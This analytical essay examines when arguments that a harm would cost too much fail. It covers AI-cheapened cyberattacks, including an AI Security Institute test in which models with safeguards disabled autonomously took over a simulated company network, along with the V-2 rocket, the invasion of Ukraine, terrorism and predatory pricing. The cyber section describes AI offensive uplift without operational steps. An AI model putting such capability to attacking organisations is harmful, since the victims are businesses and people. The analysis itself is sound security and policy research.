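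Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, look at the same change from the victims' side. They call organisations that run old software and neglect security "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Murphy and Stone suggest that many such firms have made a seemingly rational calculation that attackers will not bother with them, which means the firms are relying on a cost argument for their own safety.

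According to Murphy and Stone, the firms were broadly right to expect few attacks, but probably wrong to expect little damage from one. Human labour limited the number of attacks, because people had to take part in most stages and there were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies. In one study they cite, turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. AI can replace much of that labour, so Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to reach firms that were previously not worth attacking. They expect most of those firms to improve their defences only after suffering serious damage.

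Murphy and Stone point out that fear of arrest also held attackers back. Cheaper labour does not directly remove this deterrent, but automation may weaken it, because investigators often identify culprits from human habits that show in an attack, and an automated attack may show fewer of them.

Some evidence suggests that skill has become less of a barrier. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk users in how they organised the work, which it called orchestration, rather than in technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it can't show how common such users are among attackers in general.

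### The evidence from late 2026

At first, cheaper discovery of flaws seemed to help defenders more than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates since June 2026, but that attacks had not risen comparably by September. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By then the Linux project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

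Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The timing may explain the apparent contradiction, because the annual review covers the year to the end of August. According to the agency, as summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. The software was fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, but noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

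This fits a fall in cost better than new powers or motives. The review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In an example close to what Murphy and Stone predicted, the agency warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". Such a key was always usable, and its owner was safe mainly because nobody had thought it worth looking for.

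Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that security companies and the NCSC are both following the increase in these attacks. Some firms are so busy that they are turning clients away, according to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, but others in the industry dispute this.

The clearest evidence of what the newest models can do comes from a laboratory test. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result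 "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards or use a weaker model, and might face defenders who noticed the attack. But the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and many real companies are easier targets.

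Whether criminals would profit from such abilities depends on the price. Suppose an attempt on a real company cost $200 and one in 20 succeeded. To break even, each success would have to bring in $4,000, plus whatever it cost to collect the money. Many small businesses could lose that much. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, as in Herley's example of randomly chosen targets, each success would have to bring in $2 million. A price of $200 would therefore put many small companies at risk but would be far too high for random attacks to be profitable. Attacking one person is a much smaller job than taking over a company network. At the 2025 prices in the Enron test, a model could already read one person's mail for well under a dollar, although the attacker would first have to gain access to it.

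The NCSC's account is good evidence that AI has made attacks cheaper and more frequent. Criminals are probably now attacking targets they used to find unprofitable, but the account does not establish this. The same rise could come from criminals attacking the usual kinds of victim more often, and some known victims, such as the European Commission, were never obscure. The rise also doesn't prove that the attacks are profitable. Newcomers with cheap tools may be losing money, in which case some of them will stop.

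Better data could show whether Carlini and colleagues are right. If they are, small organisations should make up a growing share of victims, criminals should take less from each victim on average, and they should be exploiting many more than 100 flaws, including flaws in little-used programs. Allodi and colleagues' model provides another test, since cheaper tools should shorten the delay before attackers start exploiting a new flaw.

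Defenders can make attacks more expensive again. Herley suggested creating decoys, such as fake bank accounts, which waste an attacker's effort and make real targets harder to pick out. AI could make decoys cheaper to produce, but it could also make them easier to recognise. The NCSC advises most organisations to install updates and close off anything that does not need to be open. Many small firms managed without such measures because attacking them was unprofitable, but they will now have to pay for protection.

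## Weapons, invasions and terrorism that analysts thought not worth the cost

Most computer criminals want money, so outsiders can estimate roughly what a crime is worth to them. A government or a militant group may want prestige, revenge or territory, so any upper limit on its gain depends on a guess about how much it values success. In 1943, 1975 and 2022, well-informed people concluded that an adversary would gain too little from a harm to justify the cost. They were largely right about the costs, but the harm happened anyway.

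### The British debate over the V-2

Early in 1943, agents and prisoners reported that Germany was developing a rocket that could reach London from the Continent. The British government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate, and in June aerial photographs showed what looked like rockets at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, Sandys reported on 28 June that such a rocket might weigh 60 to 100 tons and carry two to eight tons of explosive. Officials had already calculated that a rocket with a ten-ton warhead landing on London every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people.

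Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe in the rocket, on both technical and economic grounds. Hunt reports in *Lost In Space*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, that Cherwell thought no single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could travel 150 to 200 miles. Hunt writes that Cherwell also doubted whether Germany, with the war going badly and more urgent needs to meet, would invest so heavily in an inefficient and inaccurate weapon.

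Cherwell raised both objections when ministers met on 29 June 1943. The official history records that he found it hard to believe the Germans would spend time and effort on a weapon so unwieldy and so difficult to reconcile with what experts then thought possible. He suspected a hoax to conceal something real, possibly a pilotless aircraft. Several sceptics, whom the history does not name, shared the economic doubt. A. D. Crow, who ran British rocket development, shared the technical one. That autumn he was the only one of eleven experts to reject the conclusion that a single-stage rocket could carry a warhead of at least a ton for 200 miles.

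Cherwell made the economic case in detail only after the V-2 attacks. In a speech to Parliament on 30 May 1945, he called the V-2 an absurd proposition economically and compared the labour it required with that of other weapons (Hansard, 1945). He had no such figures in 1943, when he was objecting to an imagined rocket of about 60 tons. He still had that weight in mind in October of that year, when he predicted that the whole story would turn out to be "a mare's nest".

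The estimate was far too high, mainly because British experts tended to assume that the rocket burned cordite, a solid fuel. It actually burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, which pumps fed into the combustion chamber. It weighed nearly 13 tons fully loaded, carried a warhead of just under a ton, and could take off from a simple platform. The mistake also affected the economic argument, since the rocket had seemed wasteful largely because of its size.

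Sandys answered the hoax theory with an economic argument of his own. He said Peenemünde was a very valuable station, so it would be absurd for Germany to stage a deception that would most likely bring a heavy air raid on it. R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, confirmed that it was one of Germany's two most important experimental establishments. Sandys's argument was sounder than Cherwell's because it required very little insight into German aims. Germany would not want to lose the station, whatever it hoped to achieve in the war. The ministers accepted Sandys's recommendation, and on the night of 17 August nearly 600 bombers set out to attack Peenemünde.

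### What the V-2 achieved and why Germany built it

The V-2 was indeed poor value for the effort it took to build. It carried about as much explosive as the V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless aircraft. But Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, estimated in his official despatch (The London Gazette, 1948) that one rocket took as much productive effort as twenty flying bombs, or six or seven fighter aircraft. Cherwell estimated that it took at least ten times the effort of a flying bomb, and perhaps twenty.

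For this effort Germany delivered about 1,000 tons of warheads to Britain in seven months, and by Cherwell's account only about half of that reached London. The Royal Air Force had dropped nearly 5,000 tons in a single raid. The rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain and many more in Antwerp and elsewhere. Even more people died making them. Hunt gives estimates of 15,000 to 25,000 deaths among the slave workers at the underground factory and its camps.

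Cherwell's figures allow a rough comparison of the two weapons. About a third of the flying bombs reached their target, so the effort that went into one rocket could have put six or seven flying bombs on London. A rocket that reached Britain had about an even chance of hitting London. The flying bomb therefore delivered about 13 times as much explosive for the same effort, or nearly seven times as much if a rocket took only as much effort as ten flying bombs.

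Other alternatives to the rocket were worth less to Germany than they seemed. In the London Gazette, Hill also warned against simply asking whether several thousand extra fighters would have been more useful. Germany lacked the pilots, ground crews, bases and fuel to operate them, and extra bombers would have faced the same shortages. The flying bomb is still a fair comparison, because it needed no pilot and burned low-grade fuel. The rocket had a longer range, so German units could still fire it at London from the Netherlands after the Allies overran northern France in the summer of 1944. But Germany had committed itself to mass-producing the rocket a year earlier.

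Jones gave his own explanation in a report of August 1944, shortly before the first rocket fell on London. *People, ideas, machines VII*, Cummings's notes on Jones's memoirs, quotes the report. Jones had worked out the rocket's technical nature by reasoning, but he thought German policy made sense only as a fantasy in which romance had replaced economy. The flying bomb did the same job far more cheaply. Germany had built the rocket, he wrote, because "no weapon yet produced has a comparable romantic appeal". The rocket rose higher than anything people had made before and struck from 200 miles away, and Jones saw the ability to destroy at a distance as one of the great expressions of human power.

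Jones was judging an enemy from outside, but German records support part of his explanation. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Neufeld found that the army's leaders, many of them old artillery officers, were enthusiastic about the psychological as well as the physical damage a missile could do. They also feared falling behind other countries in a missile race, based on very sketchy information about those countries' work. Hitler cut the project's steel allowance from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month in November 1939, but he called the missile revolutionary in 1941 and declared in July 1943 that it could decide the war.

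Some of these motives rest on a mistake about the missile's effects, such as the expectation that it would break British morale. Others, such as revenge or the wish to own the most spectacular weapon in the world, could make the missile worth having even if it changed nothing on the battlefield. Both kinds probably played a part. Hill thought that by 1944 Hitler urgently needed to show his followers that England was under attack, and tons of explosive per hour of labour was the wrong measure for that purpose.

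Neufeld's account also casts doubt on the idea that Germany weighed the rocket's costs at all. Before the summer of 1940, Germany had no coherent system for setting priorities among weapons. The army's commander ordered a missile factory in November 1938, before the missile had flown, and declared the project urgent in September 1939, both times without consulting Hitler. Each of the armed services pushed its own projects, and nobody could give up the rocket in exchange for something better. An outsider might have asked whether the rocket was worth it to Germany, but no one in Germany had properly decided that question.

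The main false premise was the upper limit on Germany's gain. Cherwell measured the rocket's value by the military damage it could do, as he would have for a British weapon. His 1945 speech suggests why he judged it this way. Britain had developed a pilotless aircraft much like the V-1 about twenty years earlier, but dropped it because it was too inaccurate for any target Britain cared about. Germany could aim at London, which covered about 700 square miles and lay within a hundred miles of foreign shores. Jones warned in his report that British experts tended to think something impossible or foolish if they had failed at it or never tried it.

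After a German test rocket crashed in Sweden in 1944, British investigators examined the wreckage. According to Cummings, they were surprised by the amount of electronic equipment and reasoned that anything so expensive must carry a warhead of at least 10,000 pounds, about five times the true figure. They no longer doubted that Germany would build the rocket, but their assumption that it would build only one worth the money now led them to overestimate the warhead. While the warhead's size was still in dispute, the Home Secretary urged the evacuation of a million people from London.

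### Forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine

War between states is rare, and both sides can usually do better by settling, so a forecaster who predicts that a crisis will pass without war is usually right. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021, most experts expected no full-scale invasion. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveys forecasts that scholars of war, military analysts and Russia specialists wrote between then and the attack on 24 February 2022. Most were in English, but some were by Russian experts. A great many of the forecasts, possibly a vast majority, were based on the view that Russia would lose too much by invading.

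The forecasts described in detail how an invasion could hurt Russia. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote that large parts of Ukraine would be difficult to occupy and govern. Victor Mironenko, who headed Ukrainian studies at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned of another Afghanistan. Others stressed sanctions on Russian energy exports or exclusion from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Several added that sanctions, isolation and casualties could threaten Putin's hold on power. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, weighed the risks and concluded that Putin was "very unlikely to launch an invasion".

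The analysts were right about how much Russia would lose by invading Ukraine. Driedger and Polianskii observe that its losses in lives, money and reputation were enormous, and that its government had plenty of information beforehand that pointed to them. By one estimate, the sanctions that followed its smaller attack in 2014 had already cost it 2.5 to 3% of its annual output. Ukraine had since invested heavily in its army, and Western policy towards Russia had stayed largely the same even after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump became president.

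Driedger and Polianskii think the forecasters missed two things. The first was the regime's growing acceptance of risk. A risk-accepting leader prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same average value. The second was misplaced certainty. The leaders thought they could predict the results better than they could, so they underrated the dangers and overrated the rewards.

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an invasion has a 40% chance of bringing a gain of 200 and a 60% chance of bringing a loss of 150. On average it loses 10, so a leader who is neutral about risk does not invade. A risk-accepting leader who gives losses only four-fifths of their full weight values the gamble at 80 − 72 = 8, and invades. A leader who is neutral about risk but believes the chance of success is 60% also invades, because the gamble then seems worth 120 − 60 = 60. An analyst who calculated the odds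 and losses correctly, and therefore predicted no invasion, would be wrong about both leaders who invade.

Considerable evidence suggests that Russia's leaders were too certain of their judgment. Former Russian officials have said that people routinely told the leadership what it wanted to hear. The heads of American intelligence reported that Putin doubted the West would respond forcefully, given high winter energy prices and political change in France and Germany. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, which froze them as soon as the war began. Its foreign minister said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Earlier sanctions had largely spared oil and gas, and in the months before the invasion German leaders had not publicly threatened to cancel Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia.

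The evidence for risk acceptance depends more on hindsight. It comes from a 2023 study by Driedger, which found that Russia had accepted increasing risk in its attacks on Georgia in 2008, on Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and on Ukraine as a whole in 2022. The 2022 invasion is the event that needs explaining, and nobody had measured the trend before it happened. Driedger and Polianskii acknowledge this, and they also allow for motives they could not confirm. Putin may have valued control of Ukraine so highly that almost any chance of getting it seemed worth taking, or he may have felt he was steadily losing Ukraine and acted to prevent that.

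If Putin did value Ukraine that highly, the assumed upper limit on his gain was also wrong. The forecasters had examined the costs much more closely than the benefits. One exception was the economist Sergei Guriev, who thought the cost made an invasion unlikely but pointed out that it might bring Putin benefits unknown to outsiders.

Driedger and Polianskii trace most of the analysts' error to an imbalance in the evidence. Well-established research showed that Russia's elite wanted to protect its wealth, that the regime wanted to survive and that its past operations had shown some caution, while the signs of recklessness were scattered and ambiguous. Analysts relied too much on the facts that came to mind most easily. Driedger and Polianskii include themselves, since they too had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely. They do not fault cost-benefit reasoning itself, which can account for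 risk acceptance, misjudged costs and an intense desire for Ukraine. But they accept that some motives may not fit, such as anger or a sense that invasion was the proper response to an insult.

The better forecasts stated what they assumed. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, concluded that there might be no invasion if Putin understood the likely reaction at home, "as one hopes he does". Harun Yilmaz asserted that the Russian government clearly understood the risks and had carefully weighed the costs and benefits. Both used a cost argument, but Hale made clear that his depended on what Putin understood, so readers could see what to check.

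Cancian argues in *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* (CSIS, 2022) that invading Ukraine was a reasonable gamble given what was known at the time. He lists five Russian assumptions that had good evidence behind them but turned out to be wrong: Ukraine was divided, President Zelensky was weak, Russia's army was effective, Ukraine's was not, and Western aid would be slow. Before the war, 40% of Ukrainians told pollsters they would not defend the country, and Zelensky's approval rating was around 31%. After a clumsy campaign in Georgia, Russia had reformed its army, which then took Crimea quickly with little bloodshed. Cancian adds that Russia might still have succeeded if Zelensky had fled or if Russian troops had secured an airfield outside Kyiv in the first days.

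This conflicts with Driedger and Polianskii's view that the Russian leadership was more optimistic than its information warranted. But the two accounts concentrate on different costs. Cancian deals mainly with the chance of a quick military victory, which many Western officials also overestimated. Most of the forecasts dealt with what would follow, especially sanctions and the burden of occupation. Russia's leaders could have had good reasons to expect to take Kyiv but poor reasons to expect the West to accept it. On either account, analysts could not safely assume that Putin would estimate the costs as they did.

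### How often the experts were right

Prominent failures can give a misleading picture of experts, so a broader sample of their predictions is useful. *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina* (Wicken and Beadle, 2024) scored 173 predictions about the war in Ukraine, made between June 2021 and June 2023 by ten of the experts most often quoted in Norwegian media. It counted a prediction as right if the expert had called the actual outcome more likely, and as half right if the expert had called it merely possible. The experts scored 81% overall, but 48% on whether Russia would invade and how the invasion would begin. Two of the ten foresaw the invasion, two called it possible, and six thought it unlikely.

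The experts who got the invasion wrong were nearly as accurate on everything else as those who got it right (86% against 90%). Wicken and Beadle consider the number of predictions too small to rank individuals. They also found that always predicting no change would have scored 80%. Many questions were about rare events, such as the use of nuclear weapons or a Russian attack on a NATO country, which the experts correctly said were unlikely.

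Cost arguments can seem reliable because they nearly always predict that nothing will happen. If only one threat in 20 is ever carried out, someone who dismisses every threat is right 95% of the time but misses every attack. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that such an argument can rule out a rare disaster.

In a poll of international relations scholars that opened on 16 December 2021, 56% of respondents said that within a year Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating, according to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. About 20% said it would not, and the rest did not know. Among specialists on the region, 60% said yes. The researchers did not ask about a full-scale invasion, and a limited operation in the east would also have made "yes" the right answer. The poll therefore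 cannot show how many scholars expected an attack on Kyiv, or whether academics predicted the invasion better than other analysts did.

### Terrorists who want people watching

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, made a famous argument about whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons. He argued that they wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Terrorists killed to attract attention and win concessions, and a hijacking or a small bomb could do that. Killing thousands would bring little extra publicity, and it might disgust the public whose support the group wanted, split its members and provoke governments into crushing it. In his view, many groups could have killed far more people than they did and chose not to.

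The argument is that killing more people helps a terrorist group only up to a point, after which each additional death does the group more harm than good. This describes many groups of the 1970s well, because they had political demands and hoped to negotiate or govern one day.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that his followers would survive a coming final war and that killing could benefit the souls of the victims. The group had once sought public support, but all its candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, and it became increasingly hostile to the rest of society. It denied responsibility for the subway attack, which makes no sense for a group that kills to get attention.

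The drawbacks Jenkins described therefore did little to deter Aum's leaders. They were no longer trying to win over the public, and their doctrine gave them a reason to want deaths apart from publicity. They also expected a police raid, which made holding back less attractive because it would not have kept the group safe. They hoped the attack would disrupt the raid, but it came two days later anyway. This immediate motive complicates the example, since distracting the police need not involve killing as many people as possible. The group's teaching is better evidence than the attack that its leaders accepted killing on a large scale.

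An earlier exception than Aum came in 1985, when a bomb destroyed an Air India aircraft and killed all 329 people on board. Jenkins revised his claim, and by 2006 he was writing that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. He noted that the worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in September 2001. He thought religious motives explained part of the change, because people who believe they are acting for God have less reason to worry about public opinion.

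The original claim has held up well as a description of typical attacks. In the large databases of terrorist incidents that begin around 1970, about half of the attacks or more killed nobody. Some of those were failed attempts to kill, so the figure doesn't measure intent, but attacks that kill hundreds are certainly very rare. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon either, though restraint may not be the reason, since groups that wanted one may have been unable to get it.

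The deaths are distributed very differently from the attacks. In 2007 Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch examined several decades of incidents and found that among the deadlier attacks, those with about a dozen deaths or more, the share that killed at least x people fell roughly in proportion to

x^(−1.4)

Attacks at least ten times as deadly are then about 1/25 as common, because 10^1.4 is about 25. The same formula implies that the deadliest 4% of these attacks cause about 40% of the deaths. A claim about what terrorists usually want can therefore be correct for nearly every attack and still not apply to the few that cause a large part of the harm.

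### Three separate errors

Cherwell misread what Germany valued, and Jenkins made the same mistake about Aum. Better information about costs does not correct this error, because someone who wants a rocket enough may build it even at twice the price. The resources an adversary is already giving up are better evidence. Jones had guessed that Germany would use its best radar operators to track serious missile tests, and by June 1943 he had learned that they had moved to Peenemünde. The move showed that Germany was committing scarce people to the work, but it did not settle which weapon was coming, and the operators' signals later revealed tests of the flying bomb.

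Suppose a cost argument leaves a 5% chance that an adversary will act, and analysts then observe preparations that are ten times as likely if it intends to act as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 34%. If the preparations are only twice as likely, because they would suit a bluff almost as well, the chance rises to less than 10%. The troops around Ukraine were hard to interpret for this reason. Expensive moves that would add nothing to a bluff therefore deserve special attention.

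Another error, which many of the forecasters in 2022 made about sanctions, is to assume that the adversary expects the same consequences we do. In such cases the actual consequences matter less than the ones the adversary expects, and others can sometimes change those expectations. Western governments could have warned Russia that they would freeze its reserves, though a leader surrounded by flatterers might not have believed them. A warning would not have deterred Aum, whose leaders did not care about the consequences that restrained other groups.

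Greater ability has opposite effects on these two errors. A very capable agent should estimate costs better than the Russian government did, so it would be less likely to start something ruinous by mistake. But calculating well does not make its aims more like ours, and outsiders may find it harder to say what it would consider a sufficient gain.

The third error is to generalize from typical groups to all groups. Even if Jenkins was right about nearly every group, a large enough number of independent groups would probably include an exception. Studying typical groups more closely does not change that, so analysts have to look for unusual ones, such as groups that have given up on public support, expect to be destroyed soon or believe that killing is good in itself. Aum fitted all three descriptions by early 1995.

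## Practices economists expected competition to end

Unlike a government or a militant group, a business nearly always has the same aim, profit. If it keeps doing something wasteful, rivals that avoid the waste can undercut it until it changes or closes. A cost argument about firms can therefore hold even if managers calculate badly, because competition penalises their mistakes whether or not they notice them. Scholars have used this kind of reasoning to dismiss predatory pricing as irrational, to predict that employers would stop discriminating by race, and to claim that American slavery would have ended by itself.

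### Selling at a loss

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out rivals, then raising prices once they are gone. The usual example was Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that the company would have been foolish to do this, and that the trial record contained little or no evidence that it had.

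A large firm loses more in a price war than its small rivals do. To force the price down, it has to serve all the customers it lures away from them. With 75% of the market, it sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if everyone's costs are equal it also loses about three times as much. The rivals can even close for a while, leave the large firm with all the unprofitable business, and reopen when it raises its prices. Even if a rival goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy its refinery cheaply and start it up again.

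Buying the rivals avoids these losses. The buyer can pay more than a business is worth under competition and still profit, because monopoly profits begin at once. Standard largely did this. By the government's count it acquired 223 businesses, and it usually gave the former owners a stake in the combined company.

McGee argued that a predator has a cheaper alternative to a price war, which is to buy its rivals, and he noted that this option is open to everyone "unless there are legal restraints". His comparison fits the 1880s better than the period in which judges relied on it, because by then American law restricted mergers that reduce competition. Those restrictions took away the cheaper option without making a price war more expensive.

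Courts relied on the argument that predatory pricing is uneconomical most famously in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Two American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for some 20 years to sell sets in the United States at a loss. The justices held, five to four, that a claim that "makes no economic sense" requires more persuasive evidence than other claims. The majority cited the economist John McGee, among others, for a consensus that predatory pricing is "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

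Several of the court's reasons were specific to the case and were good. Each company in the alleged conspiracy would have been tempted to let the others bear the losses. After two decades, the two largest sellers were still American, and the companies would have needed many years of high prices to recover what they had supposedly lost. The justices also worried that punishing price cuts too readily would discourage the competition that antitrust law is meant to protect. The general claim that predation is rare because it is unprofitable was much weaker.

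### Twenty towns

McGee compared the cost of a price war with what the predator could gain in the same market. But a firm with many markets may fight a price war in one to frighten competitors away from the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten devised a game to study this, and Rosenthal (1981) gives its payoffs in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. Town by town, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If one opens, the chain either shares the market or fights, and everyone sees what happened before the next competitor decides.

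| What happens in a town | Chain store earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor opens and the chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor opens and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain earns 20 × 2 = 40 if it shares every market. If it fights the first three competitors and the other seventeen then stay out, it earns 17 × 5 = 85. Trockel (1986) points out in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that keeping out just nine competitors earns 45, which is more than 40.

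Yet if everyone is rational, and everyone is certain of that, the chain never fights. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market for a payoff of 2 rather than fighting for a payoff of 0. The last competitor knows this and opens a shop whatever happened earlier. A fight in the 19th town therefore cannot affect the 20th, so the chain also shares in the 19th, and the competitor there opens too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten called the result a paradox because he did not expect sensible people to behave like this.

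The reasoning depends on complete certainty. Rosenthal suggested that players should instead attach some probability to every move others might make, including apparent mistakes. Small doubts about the last town then make fighting slightly less costly in the town before, and the effect can grow quickly with each earlier town.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that an ordinary chain can profit by fighting if competitors think there is a small chance that it is "strong", meaning that it gains from a fight even in the short run. A chain might be strong because it has unusually low costs or because its owner enjoys being tough. If an ordinary chain ever shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later competitor opens a shop.

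Their result can be worked out for Selten's payoffs. A competitor earns 2 or 0 by opening and 1 by staying out, so it stays out if the chance of a fight is more than one half. In the last town only a strong chain fights, so the last competitor stays out only if it thinks the chain is more likely than not to be strong. In the town before, an ordinary chain sometimes fights too. It does so just often enough that, after seeing a fight, the last competitor puts the chance of a strong chain at one half. The total chance of a fight is then twice the chance that the chain is strong, so a belief of one quarter is enough to make the next-to-last competitor hesitate. With three towns left, the figure is one eighth. With n towns left, it is

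(1/2)^n

A doubt of one in a thousand is enough to keep a competitor out when ten towns are left, because 2^10 is 1,024. In a game of 20 towns, the first eleven competitors stay out and the chain earns 55 from those towns, possibly without fighting anyone. It earns 18 on average from the last nine, the same as by sharing. Its total is 73, so an ordinary chain earns 33 more than it would by sharing every town, even though the suspicion about it is false.

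Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, add that deterrence can still work even if every competitor knows the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, granted McGee's premise that a profit-seeking firm always does better in a single market by sharing than by fighting. In their model, competitors see a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone who enters. If the firm keeps fighting, only a few competitors will enter, however many markets there are. In their example, staying out is worth at least three-quarters of what sharing would bring a competitor. If competitors initially think the chance that the firm follows the rule is about one in a thousand, at most four enter, and if they think it is one in a million, at most nine do. Price wars can therefore be rare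 because the threat of them deters competitors.

Doubt is unnecessary if there is no last town. In Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, an incumbent with full information faces possible entry for ever. With Selten's payoffs for the chain, a fight costs it 2 and each later period without a competitor brings an extra 3. If competitors who expect a fight stay away, fighting pays as long as

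2 ≤ 3 × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is the value the chain places on a unit of profit one period later. The condition holds if δ is at least 0.4, and most firms are far more patient than that. But Rey and colleagues also find that peaceful sharing can be stable in the same market if competitors expect it. The models prove that predation can be rational, and they leave its frequency to be settled by evidence.

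McGee used too short a horizon. He counted the full cost of a price war but left out part of the gain, the reputation for wasteful aggression. That reputation is valuable to anyone who will face many challengers, and this could include AIs that threaten one another.

### How often firms have tried it

The evidence on how often predatory pricing occurs is poor. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan's *Predatory Pricing* compares two surveys of lawsuits. Roland Koller, whose 1969 dissertation called predatory pricing a myth, examined 23 cases with adequate records and found seven attempts, of which four succeeded. Zerbe and Cooper covered Koller's cases from 1940 onwards, added others up to 1982, and found predation in 27 of 40. Both surveys leave out disputes that were settled and rivals who gave in or sold out without suing.

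Koller's low numbers may also reflect the law. In 1936 Congress passed an act under which a large firm that kept undercutting a small local rival was almost certain to lose in court. Only six of his 23 cases date from before that year, but they include two of the four successes. If firms avoided predatory pricing after 1936 because it was illegal, its rarity is evidence of deterrence and only weak evidence about whether the practice would be profitable. Judges who take the rarity as proof that predation is irrational may weaken the law that kept it rare. Bolton and colleagues report that no predatory pricing plaintiff won on the merits in federal court between a second Supreme Court decision in 1993 and the time they wrote.

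They also list cases in which firms clearly sold at a loss. A group of shipping companies sent empty ships to Hankow in China to underbid an outside competitor. American Tobacco secretly controlled firms that sold at low prices in a rival's territory until the rival sold its business. A later study of Standard Oil found predatory tactics, though not necessarily predatory pricing.

McGee suggested that anyone who doubted his logic look at what predators paid for the businesses they bought. A price war could be worthwhile if it lowered those prices by more than it cost, but he thought this very unlikely. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, studied the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry between 1887 and 1914. They found that two of its price wars were predatory, and that their clearest effect was to lower the price of buying new entrants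 and small rivals. McGee had treated price wars and acquisitions as alternatives, but the company used them together.

Their results support him on one point. The company fought only when fighting cost it relatively little, so the expense limited predation but did not prevent it.

Rey and colleagues say that official interest in the subject has revived, mostly because of large technology companies. In 2019 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm for selling below cost to target a smaller competitor, Icera.

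### Employers who pay for prejudice

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as something an employer buys. An employer who is prejudiced against Black workers behaves as though their wage were higher than it is. Let w_B be the wage of Black workers, w_W the wage of equally productive white workers and d the strength of the prejudice. The employer hires Black workers only if

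w_B × (1 + d) ≤ w_W

Suppose Black workers earn $16 an hour and white workers earn $20. An employer with d = 0.1 treats Black workers as if they cost $17.60 and hires them. An employer with d = 0.5 treats them as if they cost $24, so it hires white workers instead and pays $4 more for every hour of work.

If enough employers have little or no prejudice, they can use their lower costs to expand. Their demand for Black workers raises those workers' wages until the wage gap closes, and prejudiced employers have to change, accept lower profits or leave the market. Milton Friedman drew this conclusion in 1962, arguing that in a free market, rivals who don't share such employers' preferences tend to drive them out. Kenneth Arrow objected that a theory that implies discrimination will disappear cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

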